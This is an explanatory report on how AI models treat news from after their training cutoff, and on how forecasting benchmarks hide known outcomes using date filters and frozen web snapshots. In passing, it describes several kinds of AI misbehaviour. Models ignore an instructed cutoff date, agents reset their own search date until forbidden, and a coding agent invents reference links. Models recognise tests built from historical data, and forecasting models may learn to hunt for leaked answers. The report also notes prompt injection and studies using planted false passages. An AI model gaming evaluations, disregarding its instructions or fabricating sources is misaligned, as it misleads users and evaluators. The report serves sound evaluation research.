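Gemini 3's mistake was to treat the idea that the date was later than its training data suggested as an extraordinary claim. People always use a model after its cutoff, usually months after, so this should have been its first assumption. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposed telling models during training that search results will at some point surprise them, as the news would surprise a person who had spent months in a cave.

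*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues more generally that a system should have no fixed rule for choosing between memory and outside text when they conflict. It attaches a learned confidence to each fact the model states and expresses trust in the outside text as an explicit number that people can inspect and change.

Models can also misjudge news in ways other than discounting surprises. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gave forecasting models recent articles and found that they tended to put too much weight on the latest headlines and too little on long-run trends. One model had correctly predicted a return to normal, but after seeing the headlines it predicted the opposite with too much confidence.

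No study seems to have directly measured how models' disbelief grows as news becomes more surprising. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) uses a suitable method. It gives four leading models real news articles, without access to search, and counts how many they label fake. But its first experiment compares entertainment news with hard news, not expected events with unexpected ones.

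### When the user may be lying

Models have good reason to be suspicious. People do show chatbots forged screenshots and invented news, sometimes to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and a model that believed every user would be easy to manipulate. Another reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* plausibly guessed that Gemini's doubts might be a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to take over a model, often by convincing it of something strange about its situation.

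Skepticism also has benefits. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims and accepted fake content, even after Full Fact had published corrections. Making models more trusting in general would make this problem worse.

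In further *FutureBench* results, a general instruction to be careful does not solve the problem either. The table covers only events after the models' cutoffs. "Checked" means the model was instructed to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to answer mainly from it, and to decline to answer if the passage failed.

| Model | True passage, correct answer | Same, checked | False passage, planted answer | Same, checked |
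|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7% | 63.4% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0% | 62.5% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86.6% | 82.4% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 78.0% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 86.2% | 83.7% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 56.0% | 71.6% | 60.9% |

In all six models, checking reduced correct answers more than false ones, and o4-mini even gave more false answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more cautious, but it withheld 290 correct answers along with the false ones.

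This is less damning than it looks. Lai and Huang gave the models a single passage with no source, and a well-written falsehood about an unfamiliar event contains nothing to give it away. A person locked in a room with the same paragraph would do no better. (Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the passages and graded most of the answers, which may have introduced some errors.)

A model needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell an honest user from a liar. A real event of any size leaves traces that the user doesn't control, so the model can search for reports from unconnected outlets. If the event would have come after the model's cutoff, its absence from the model's memory is not evidence, because the model would have no memory of it whether or not it happened. ChatGPT treated this absence as proof when it replied, "That didn't happen."

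If the model can't search, it can still say that its information ends at a certain date and that it can't confirm the report. That answer doesn't accept a liar's claim or mislead an honest user. CJR points out that the confident denials risked convincing people who had the facts right that somebody had manipulated them. The stakes also matter, because editing a newsletter on the assumption that its news is true does little harm if the assumption is wrong, whereas moving money based on a screenshot could lose a lot of it.

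### What search has fixed

When models do search, they get most facts about recent events right. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial products on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half had widely known answers, and the other half came from articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025. One of these asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Each question offered "not enough information" as an option.

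GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Searching raised their accuracy on the news questions to 83%, from 37% for GPT-5 mini and 24% for Grok.

Mistral Small had a search tool but used it on only 39 of 191 news questions, 38 of which it answered correctly. On the other 152, it usually chose "not enough information" without searching. Its instructions were to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a setup mistake, while Grok received it and searched anyway. The researchers could not reliably tell when the other two products, from Anthropic and Google, had searched.

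Part of the good performance depended on how the questions were worded. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each product by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it ignored the gap in its knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok scored 0.83 to 0.85 when a question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but only 0.57 to 0.58 when it didn't. *Wired*'s question about Maduro apparently had no date either. Perplexity also told the magazine that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which reduced the computing effort it spent on the answer. If so, the system checked the event less because it sounded made up.

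These were small models from 2025, but chatbots still had the problem in September 2026. In the Tom's Guide test in which Claude wrongly named an old iPhone, all three chatbots correctly said who had won that summer's World Cup and what Apple had added to Siri. But only ChatGPT correctly named Claude Fable 5.1 as the newest flagship Claude model. Claude named Opus 5 and said that Fable 5.1 was not yet widely available, which suggests that it had found some current information and combined it with older information.

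Products built for other purposes may not look anything up. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Google's coding tool to convert a website to another format. The agent offered to add references for some statements about a war, but every link it supplied led to a missing page. It had taken 2026 for the future and invented the addresses. The ordinary Gemini chatbot returned several current, working links for the same request.

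## Hiding known outcomes from forecasting systems, from 2022

Outdated information can make a chatbot answer questions about the news wrongly, but forecasting tests on past events depend on it, because a system that already knows the outcome isn't forecasting. Researchers therefore need to limit the system to web pages from before the outcome. For years, many tried to do this by setting a date filter on an ordinary search engine, but these filters let through a lot of later information.

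### Asking about events that have already happened

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, as the benchmarks ForecastBench and FutureX do. But a question about an election may take months or years to settle, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* describes this slow feedback as the main drawback of live tests.

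In *backtesting*, researchers choose questions whose outcomes they already know, show the system only evidence from before a chosen date, and score its forecasts the same day instead of waiting for the outcomes. They can also rerun the same questions with another model or search tool. Autocast, from 2022, took its evidence from a fixed collection of old documents. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later backtests let the system search the web and relied on the search engine's date filter or on pages' stated publication dates to exclude later pages.

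Suppose a forecasting system has to answer, as of 5 December 2025, whether the United States will capture Nicolás Maduro by 1 February 2026. A fair backtest would let it read about the American military build-up in the Caribbean, but not about Maduro's capture on 3 January.

### What a date filter lets through

A date filter selects pages by the date the search engine has recorded for them. The agent then opens the current version of each page, including anything added since that date.

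El Lahib and colleagues give the example of a question, opened in November 2021, on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017 but that its editors had updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text, but a box of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

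Checking the date printed on a page doesn't solve this. One page gave 2020 as its last update but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A model can also infer an answer from what a page omits. CNN's timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran from 1951 to 2025 without mentioning a war, which could reveal the answer to a question about whether the two countries would be at war by 2024.

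Forecasting researchers had known of such cases only from anecdotes. To find out how common they are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 settled questions from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with outcomes from 2021 to 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, which the researchers ran through Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They collected up to about 100 pages per question from each search engine. This gave them 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

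Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded how much each page revealed, from 0 (nothing from after the cutoff that bears on the question) to 4 (the answer itself). About a third of the pages from each search engine contained some information from after the cutoff. The table shows how many questions had at least one page graded at each level or higher.

| At least one page with | Google | DuckDuckGo |
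|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic (1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint about the outcome (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Strong evidence of the outcome (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's grades are fairly reliable. On 134 pages that people also graded, the model gave the same grade as they did 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same grade, and most disagreements were by one step.

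Date filters let through more later information when the cutoff is older, because pages have had longer to change. On Google, 46.3% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021, compared with 26.6% when it was in 2025. The 2025 cutoffs were at most a year and a half old when the study came out, so an evaluator using a date filter to search last year's web should expect about a quarter of the pages to contain newer information.

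### How much the leaks raise a score

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

(*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

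El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. They used only questions for which Google returned at least one page with the answer, and varied which pages the model received.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information (grade 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 |
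| Weak hint or more (grades 2 to 4) | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Strong evidence or more (grades 3 and 4) | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| The answer (grade 4) | 2.6 | 0.129 |

With clean pages, the model did no better than with no pages, and hardly better than a coin toss. With fewer than five leaking pages, it looked like a very good forecaster. It did slightly better when it had pages with strong evidence as well as the pages that contained the answer. The researchers think the extra pages kept it from overreacting to a passage it had misread.

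The table exaggerates the effect on a whole benchmark, because it covers only questions with a known leak and gives the model the leaking pages without the seventy clean ones around them. The clean pages may also have been unusually poor sources, because people keep updating the most useful pages, so discarding every page with later information probably discards many of the best ones. And since gpt-oss-120b both graded the pages and made the forecasts, it may have misread the same passage in the same way twice. Even so, a drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is far larger than the differences researchers usually want to measure between forecasting systems.

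### Frozen pages in a live ranking

El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or dated snapshots, though they did not test either. The forecasting company FutureSearch had already built snapshots for its 2025 benchmark, *Bench to the Future*. It saved web pages before the questions were resolved, so nobody could later add the outcomes to the saved copies. A related-articles box on a saved page stays as it was on the day of capture, and the evaluator knows that day without relying on the date on the page.

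FutureSearch's system runs the agent's query on live Google and discards every result that isn't in its store of old pages. The agent reads only old pages, but Google's ranking of them reflects what people find relevant now.

In the Maduro example, suppose a small defense website had reported in November 2025 that American troops were rehearsing a raid. At the time, the report would have been one of thousands about Venezuela. After the capture, other sites would have linked to it and readers would have searched for it, so Google might now list it first. The report would have been public before the cutoff, but a forecaster working in December 2025 would have had to find it and decide that it mattered.

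FutureSearch acknowledges this bias. An evaluator can avoid live ranking by building a search index from the snapshot alone. This may not remove the bias, because the language model that matches queries to pages may have learned from text written after the event. The size of the bias is hard to know without ranking the same pages both live and with the snapshot index, then comparing the forecasts.

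### What the model remembers

A snapshot cannot hide what the model learned in training. Fable 5.2 learned of Maduro's capture in training, so it can answer the question correctly without opening a page.

A model can be told to ignore everything after 5 December 2025, but it may not comply. *ExAnte* (2025) tests how well models follow this kind of instruction on tasks that include predicting stock prices and answering questions. Models often use later knowledge in their reasoning despite an explicit cutoff. This may be hard to notice, because a model trained on news of the capture might never mention it but still give too much weight to the evidence for a raid.

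Researchers can also try to remove facts from a model, which is called *machine unlearning*. *ExAnte* explains that this removal is permanent, while each forecasting question has its own cutoff. A model made to forget January 2026 for a question dated December 2025 would lack facts it needs for a question dated March 2026. Producing a separate model for every question is impractical.

A strong forecasting result is less convincing if the model may have remembered the outcomes. In 2024, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, published a report titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier forecasting system, replied that a replication found lower performance on questions better separated from the training data, and that the underlying model's claimed cutoff was probably wrong. Some people doubted the replication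 too. Without a reliable cutoff date, it is hard to say which side is right.

The dependable solution is to choose questions that were resolved after the model's training cutoff. Published cutoffs can be too early, so it makes sense to leave a gap between the cutoff and the first resolution date. Even a good question set becomes less useful as newer models are trained. Autocast's documents still stop before the outcomes were known, but newer models have learned many of those outcomes in training.

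For Fable 5.2 and a snapshot from 5 December 2025, the Maduro question is therefore useless, while "Who will win the 2026 World Cup?" should work, because the tournament ended after the training cutoff. But every question that passes this test concerns an event at least half a year after the last page in the snapshot. Testing this model's forecasts for the coming week requires a newer snapshot.

### Replaying the news day by day

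Real forecasters read the news every day and revise their forecasts. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this by releasing dated articles one day at a time. The simulation begins on 24 December 2025 with 7.12 million articles in the search index, the oldest from January 2023. When an agent finishes a day, it gives a command to move to the next, and the new day's articles become searchable. About 244,000 more articles are added by late March 2026.

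The articles come from Common Crawl News, a public archive whose dated copies don't change when a newspaper edits the original. Goel and colleagues ruled out commercial search services such as Brave after finding faults in their date filtering. They built their own index, switched off web access, and blocked the agents' access to files from later dates.

They wrote 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles, with answers that became known between 1 January and 28 March, after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. The agents don't choose from a list. They have to think of up to five possible answers and give each a probability. Each question *q* then receives a *Brier skill score*:

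BSS(*q*) = 1 − Σₒ (*p*(*o*) − 1[*o* = *y*])².

Here *y* is the true answer, and the sum covers the agent's answers, plus *y* if the agent left it out. The bracket is 1 for the true answer and 0 for any other. Higher scores are better, unlike in the ordinary Brier score. An agent that gives 60% to the right answer and 30% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.75. If it swaps the two probabilities, it scores 0.15. An agent that gives no answer scores 0, and one that gives 100% to a wrong answer scores −1.

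GPT 5.5, since superseded, was the best of the five models, and its top answer was right for about 25% of the questions. The open-weight models, run with their recommended software, had negative skill scores, so they would have scored higher by making no forecasts. In 27.4% of its wrong final forecasts, GPT 5.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%.

Goel and colleagues also changed what GPT 5.5 could read and when it made its forecasts:

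| Articles available | How GPT 5.5 forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 December only | Revising its forecasts through the simulation | 17.9% |
| New articles every day | Revising its forecasts through the simulation | 24.8% |
| Up to the day before the answer | Taking each question separately | 31.2% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of old evidence better than a comparison with the live web could, because none of the articles reveal the outcome. Withholding at most three months of news lowered the model's accuracy by about seven percentage points, a relative drop of more than a quarter. Some of the benefit of fresh news probably came from the final days, when the result of an election or a court case may already be fairly clear.

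In the second and third rows, the model could reach the same articles before each deadline. It did worse in the daily simulation because it didn't revise its forecasts enough. In a related experiment, the researchers started all the agents from Qwen3.6 Plus's poor forecasts. None of the agents raised its score to zero, even after three months of news and after learning that these forecasts were scoring below zero.

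Search quality also mattered. When GPT 5.5 received only the results of one search for the question's title, on the day before the answer, its accuracy was about half the 31.2% it reached with a full search.

A few of the questions had betting markets on Polymarket. GPT 5.5 was ahead of the traders on some, such as the winner of the Super Bowl, and well behind on others, such as the Grammys. On who would become prime minister of Nepal, its forecasts moved in the same direction as the market but later. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay to missing sources, especially social media posts. A forecaster limited to a snapshot of news articles can therefore look slow because it lacks information the traders have.

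The way researchers write questions can also leak information. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points by often predicting that nothing would happen, for example that nobody would receive a new appointment. That would often have been a sensible forecast in December 2025, but Goel and colleagues wrote the questions from later news articles, and newspapers mostly report appointments that have happened. An agent that worked this out could score better by always predicting that something would happen, and freezing the web would not prevent this.

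### Past webs for sale

By late 2026, researchers no longer had to build their own archives. Three companies had launched services that let an agent search the web as it stood on a date the customer chose.

| Service | Launch | How far back | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa Snapshot | 17 September 2026, as a research preview | Two decades | Search and page contents |
| Epochal Time Portal | 24 November 2026 | About 30 years | Search, page contents and a sandbox |
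| Perplexity Time Machine | 25 November 2026 | 365 days at standard prices | Search and page contents |

Exa, a search company that serves AI developers, advertises Snapshot for testing prediction models and for repeatable evaluations. Exa's *Changelog* (2026) describes the date as a single setting that developers add to a search request. Keenable, which sells access to a web index, also offers searches of historical pages, under the name Time Machine.

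Three co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI started Epochal to build models that predict events. By the company's count, its archive has more than a trillion pages, and for the busiest sites a customer can choose the version from a particular minute. Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026) explains that the service also includes a Linux sandbox whose clock, software and downloads match the chosen date. With only a search tool restricted to old pages, an agent could still discover the real date by checking the clock or installing a recent program.

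A picture of the product in Le Monde Informatique shows a question, asked as of 31 December 1995, about whether a computer could beat a chess champion. The archive may well contain nothing about IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, but any current language model learned about the match in training. Thirty years of pages are useful for studying how a model reasons from old evidence, or for testing a model trained only on old text, but only the last year or so is much use for measuring how well today's models forecast.

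According to 24.kg's *Новая компания Epochal научит искусственный интеллект предсказывать будущее*, Epochal matches its sandboxes to each model's training period because models can recognize tests that use historical data.

Perplexity's 365-day limit is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, but it makes tests hard to repeat. On 5 December 2026, a customer on the standard plan can go back only as far as 5 December 2025. If the limit moves forward daily, that date is out of range the next day, and the customer can't rerun the test on a new model. An evaluator who wants comparable scores over several years has to save the pages or use another service.

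All these archives also depend on what websites allow. Some news publishers already block the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old pages, to keep AI companies from reading old articles there, according to *Perplexity научила ИИ искать в интернете так, будто он ещё не знает* (2026). If more publishers do this, a 2027 snapshot may contain less news than a 2025 one.

### Perplexity's 0.94 and 0.77

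Perplexity tested Time Machine on Polymarket questions. AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026) reports that Perplexity's system scored 0.94 with live search and 0.77 with the frozen web. Perplexity was measuring its own product, and the newsletter doesn't include the scoring method or the number of questions.

The gap of 0.17 does not mean that a frozen web makes a system worse at forecasting. The events were already over, so live search could simply find the results. The gap combines two effects:

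0.94 − 0.77 = (live search now − live search then) + (live search then − frozen search).

"Live search then" is the score the same system would have had on the live web before the events settled. The first difference is the advantage of being able to look up the answer. The second is the loss from pages that the archive missed or ranks differently. Perplexity's two figures give only the sum of these differences. The first is probably much larger, given the effect of a few leaking pages in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment. But if the archive has few pages, some of the gap comes from using the archive, and 0.77 understates what the system could have done at the time.

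The 0.77 could also be too high if the model had learned some of the outcomes in training. To rule this out, Perplexity would need to show that the questions settled after the model's training cutoff.

Perplexity also reported that nearly 99% of pages came with a snapshot date and that leakage from after the cutoff was below 0.5%, according to AI in Testing Daily. Automated checks produced both figures. If the leakage figure is a share of pages, it is far lower than the one-third of pages that leaked through date filters, although the two checks may define leakage differently. If 0.5% of pages leak, an agent that reads 100 of them still has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, chance of seeing at least one leak. With ten pages, the chance is about 5%. Most leaks wouldn't reveal the answer, and they probably cluster on a few subjects, so the real risk for a typical question is lower. The share of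 questions for which the agent found the outcome would be a more useful figure.

Leaks do more damage when a company uses the frozen web for training. A model rewarded for correct forecasts is also rewarded for finding a page that reveals the result, and it may learn to look for such pages. A model that Perplexity trained with Time Machine scored 0.80 on political events of 2026, against 0.79 for what *Perplexity научила ИИ искать в интернете так, будто он ещё не знает* calls a classical forecast. Perplexity's own automated judge did the scoring, and a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance unless there were a great many questions.

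### Answers to test questions on the open web

Tests unrelated to forecasting can leak too, because researchers publish the questions and answers online. Researchers at the data company Scale AI found that search agents retrieved the answers to about 3% of benchmark questions this way. Many came from Hugging Face, where people share test sets. An agent that searches for the wording of a hard chemistry question may find the question posted with its answer.

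This can add at most about three percentage points to a score, and less if the agent would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. That is still enough to reorder two closely matched models. Blocking Hugging Face helps, but Scale's further experiments suggested the site may not be the only source. People copy questions into papers, blog posts and other collections, and an evaluator can't list every address in advance.

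A snapshot from before the benchmark's release excludes every copy, whatever its web address. A year-old snapshot therefore protects a benchmark released last month, but it may contain the answers to one released two years ago.

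## What year-old evidence does to an answer, from 2025

Even when a snapshot leaks no later information, the system is still reasoning from old pages. The live web is full of old pages too, but the snapshot lacks the newer pages that would have corrected them. In 2025, researchers began to measure how outdated evidence affects answers.

### Old passages, with and without a correction

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model used each pair of old and new sentences to write a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The researchers then tested three open models on 10,000 of these questions. They gave the models the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told them to prefer the newest information.

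The table shows how the models did when given one passage that contained the current answer and two that were on the topic but didn't help. The last two columns show how they did when the researchers added one outdated passage.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, outdated passage added | Wrong, outdated passage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 80.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 68.5% | 19.4% |
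| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 53.7% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model answered that it didn't know. Unhelpful passages did little damage by comparison. Even with six of them, the largest model answered 92.6% of the questions correctly. An outdated passage is more dangerous because it answers the question, and nothing in its wording shows that it is outdated.

In these tests the correction was always available, but a snapshot from before the change contains only the outdated passage. Ouyang and colleagues found that models given only an outdated passage often gave a confident wrong answer, whereas models given nothing relevant mostly answered that they didn't know.

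These were fairly small models from 2024, and current ones are probably better at comparing dates. But however well a model compares dates, it can't recover an answer that none of the pages contain. At best, it can say how old its information is, and it can't do that if the evaluator has set the stated date to match the snapshot.

### A search engine set to an earlier year

In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) varied only the search tool's cutoff date. They took the abstracts of papers from yearly lists of scientific breakthroughs and hid half or three quarters of the words at random. An agent had to fill in the gaps using a Google search limited to results from before the cutoff, which was set three years before each paper's publication, at publication, or three years after.

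The researchers scored each completed abstract by how close its meaning was to the original's, with 1 as a perfect match. An abstract with half its words hidden scored about 0.66 before the agent filled in anything.

| Model | Papers from | Search ends 3 years before | Search ends at publication | Search ends 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2003 | 0.764 | 0.689 | 0.677 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2015 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
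| GPT-4 Turbo | 2003 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2015 | 0.833 | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o | 2003 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o | 2015 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.928 |

Xian and colleagues conclude that the search date affects performance, and that it affects better models less. The second conclusion looks safer than the first. If old search results consistently hurt performance, the first column would have the lowest score in every row, but it does in only three of the six. The 2015 list has only 12 papers, so some of these differences could be due to chance. El Lahib and colleagues later showed that Google's date filter also lets through pages from after the cutoff, which would make any effect harder to detect.

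The effect was also likely to be small here because the models date from 2024 and had probably learned about these famous papers in training. Their instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge if the search didn't help. The text of a 2003 abstract also never changes, so an old search tool could fail to supply it but was unlikely to supply an outdated version. The results are therefore encouraging for cases where evidence is missing and the model remembers the subject well, but they provide little evidence of what happens when a source has become false.

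In a second test, the agent could choose among search tools that each covered a single year. By default it chose the most recent. When told to reason step by step about the topic first, it tried other years. With this instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the 2015 papers rose from 0.783 to 0.859, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.794 to 0.607. Xian and colleagues scored only the finished text, so their results don't show how often either model picked the right year.

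Agents in the main experiment also tended to reset the search date themselves, until the researchers forbade it. An agent in a snapshot can't do that, and in a test like *OWE-Bench* it can't see the date either.

### When the search finds nothing

One of the abstracts was about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans that scientists identified from remains in a Siberian cave. With its search tool limited to 2004, the agent found nothing and correctly inferred that the discovery came later. But it then decided to fill the gaps with only what people knew up to 2004, setting aside the knowledge it needed to restore a later paper.

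That agent knew the date limit, but one that doesn't may take an empty search as evidence that the event never happened. Bayes' rule applies to an empty search as it does to a news report, with the probability of finding nothing in place of the probability of the report.

Suppose a model's training leads it to assign a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, to the United States having captured Nicolás Maduro. If it treats its search results as today's web, it will expect a real capture to show up in them 99% of the time. Finding nothing then cuts the odds to 19 × 0.01 = 0.19, or a probability of about 16%. If it accounts for the pages stopping on 5 December 2025, it should expect to find nothing whether or not the capture happened, and the probability stays at 95%.

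The effect is strongest for the biggest events, because their absence from the search results is the hardest to explain. For a minor appointment that a search would miss 30% of the time, the same calculation lowers the model's confidence only from 95% to 85%. This is the reverse of a chatbot rejecting a new report because it relies on old memory, since here the model has the newer information and may give it up because the pages are old.

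*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) comes closest to measuring this effect. Its team came from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. The researchers first gave six models questions from BrowseComp, the set of hard-to-find facts, without a search tool. They then let the models search BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed collection of documents, after removing from its index the documents that people had labeled as supporting each answer. Each model had four attempts at a question and needed one correct answer.

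All six models answered fewer questions correctly with the depleted search tool than from memory. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and none reached 10% with the tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

The search logs may explain this. More than half of the queries contained an idea that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved, so the models were largely checking guesses. When the index contained supporting documents, four models that the researchers examined used them less than a third of the time. An agent that searches for confirmation has little to base its answer on when there is none, and these agents didn't reliably return to their original guess.

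A year-old snapshot puts a newer model in a similar position whenever a question concerns the months in between. The model may know the answer, and the pages that would confirm it don't exist yet. The comparison has several weaknesses, though:

- The researchers left in documents that looked relevant but were misleading. Some of the damage may have come from these and not from the silence. A snapshot has no decoys chosen for the purpose, although its old pages can do the same job.
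- The instructions differed. Without search, the models had to commit to their best guess. With search, most had instructions to cross-check sources and note uncertainty. The scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so part of the drop may be a loss of willingness to guess.
- BrowseComp asks about obscure facts that a model may only half remember. A model that has read thousands of articles about Maduro's capture should be harder to talk out of it.
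- Nobody told the models that documents were missing. An evaluator can tell an agent when its snapshot ends.

So snapshots probably don't cause a drop of the same size, but they might still cause one. To test this directly, researchers could ask the same model the same questions on a snapshot, with and without telling it the snapshot's date, and count how often it abandons a correct answer from memory.

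The team also wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, the models it tested got fewer than 2% right. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% per attempt, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so much of the models' apparent search ability on an older set of questions is memory.

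### How quickly facts go out of date

A simple formula gives a feel for how much a year matters. Suppose facts of some kind change at an average rate of *r* times a year, and that the chance of a change is the same at every moment. The share still true after *t* years is then

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*rt*).

If a conclusion depends on several facts all being true, and the facts change independently, their rates of change add up. A conclusion that needs five facts with a rate of 0.1 each is as likely to become outdated as one that needs a single fact with a rate of 0.5.

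| Changes per year (*r*) | Time until half are out of date | Still true after one year | Five such facts all still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 61% | 8% |
| 2 | 4 months | 14% | almost never |

The right-hand column matters most for an agent that writes reports. Even if the agent checks each of its five premises against a good source, and each has about a nine-in-ten chance of being true, there is about a 39% chance that its conclusion relies on at least one false premise.

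The formula assumes that facts change at a constant rate, but changes are often scheduled, so a president's chance of leaving office is small for years and then large for one day. It also assumes that facts change independently, but an election can replace a leader, a cabinet and several policies at once. If all five premises depended on that one event, the conclusion would hold 90% of the time instead of 61%. A conclusion can also still be true when one of its premises is false. Finally, *t* should be measured from when somebody last checked the fact, not from the snapshot date. A page from December 2023 is three years old in December 2026, even in a snapshot from 2025, and at *r* = 0.1 each of its facts has a 74% chance of still being true.

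Most published rates measure edits. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) used the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles to measure how long each piece of content lasted before something noticeably different replaced it. The median was 46 days for an article's opening sentence, 93 days for section text, and about ten years for entries in the summary box. The categories at the foot of the page never changed. In the formula, 93 days corresponds to an *r* of 2.7, which would leave 7% of section text current after a year.

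That greatly overstates how many facts change, because people also reword sentences that were already true. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) studied why entries for more than 2,500 Premier League footballers were edited in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In a sample of 200 changes from 2020, only about 10% reflected a real-world change. The rest were corrections or late additions. They also checked all 42 recorded properties for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo over 2018 and found 27 changes, two of which reflected real-world changes. That gives an *r* of about 0.05 per property, though only for one person in one year.

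Averages like this hide large differences. Shrinivasan and Razniewski observe that young footballers tend to change teams about once a year and older ones every three or four years. If those rates are constant, a year-old page has the right team for 37% of the young players and about three quarters of the older ones.

The assumption of a constant rate also fails in a consistent direction. In every group of Wikipedia content that changed at all, Karhade found that the longer something had lasted, the less likely it was to change next. A more general formula allows for this:

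*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ),

where τ sets the time scale and κ is below 1 if survival makes further survival more likely. Karhade's values of κ for Wikipedia ran from 0.17 to 0.70. With κ = 0.5 and τ = 4 years, a brand-new fact has a 61% chance of lasting a year, the same as with *r* = 0.5. A fact that has already lasted nine years has a 92% chance of lasting a tenth. So the newest items in a snapshot, which are often the ones an agent most wants, are also the likeliest to be wrong a year later.

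Software can use such estimates to filter its sources. *HALO* (2025), a method for removing outdated facts from databases, sets a fact's half-life at half the average time between updates. The constant-rate formula would give 0.69 of that time, so *HALO* discounts old facts somewhat faster.

### AI progress as seen from December 2025

Few subjects have changed as much in a year as AI itself. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports on their *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold in a year.

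The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

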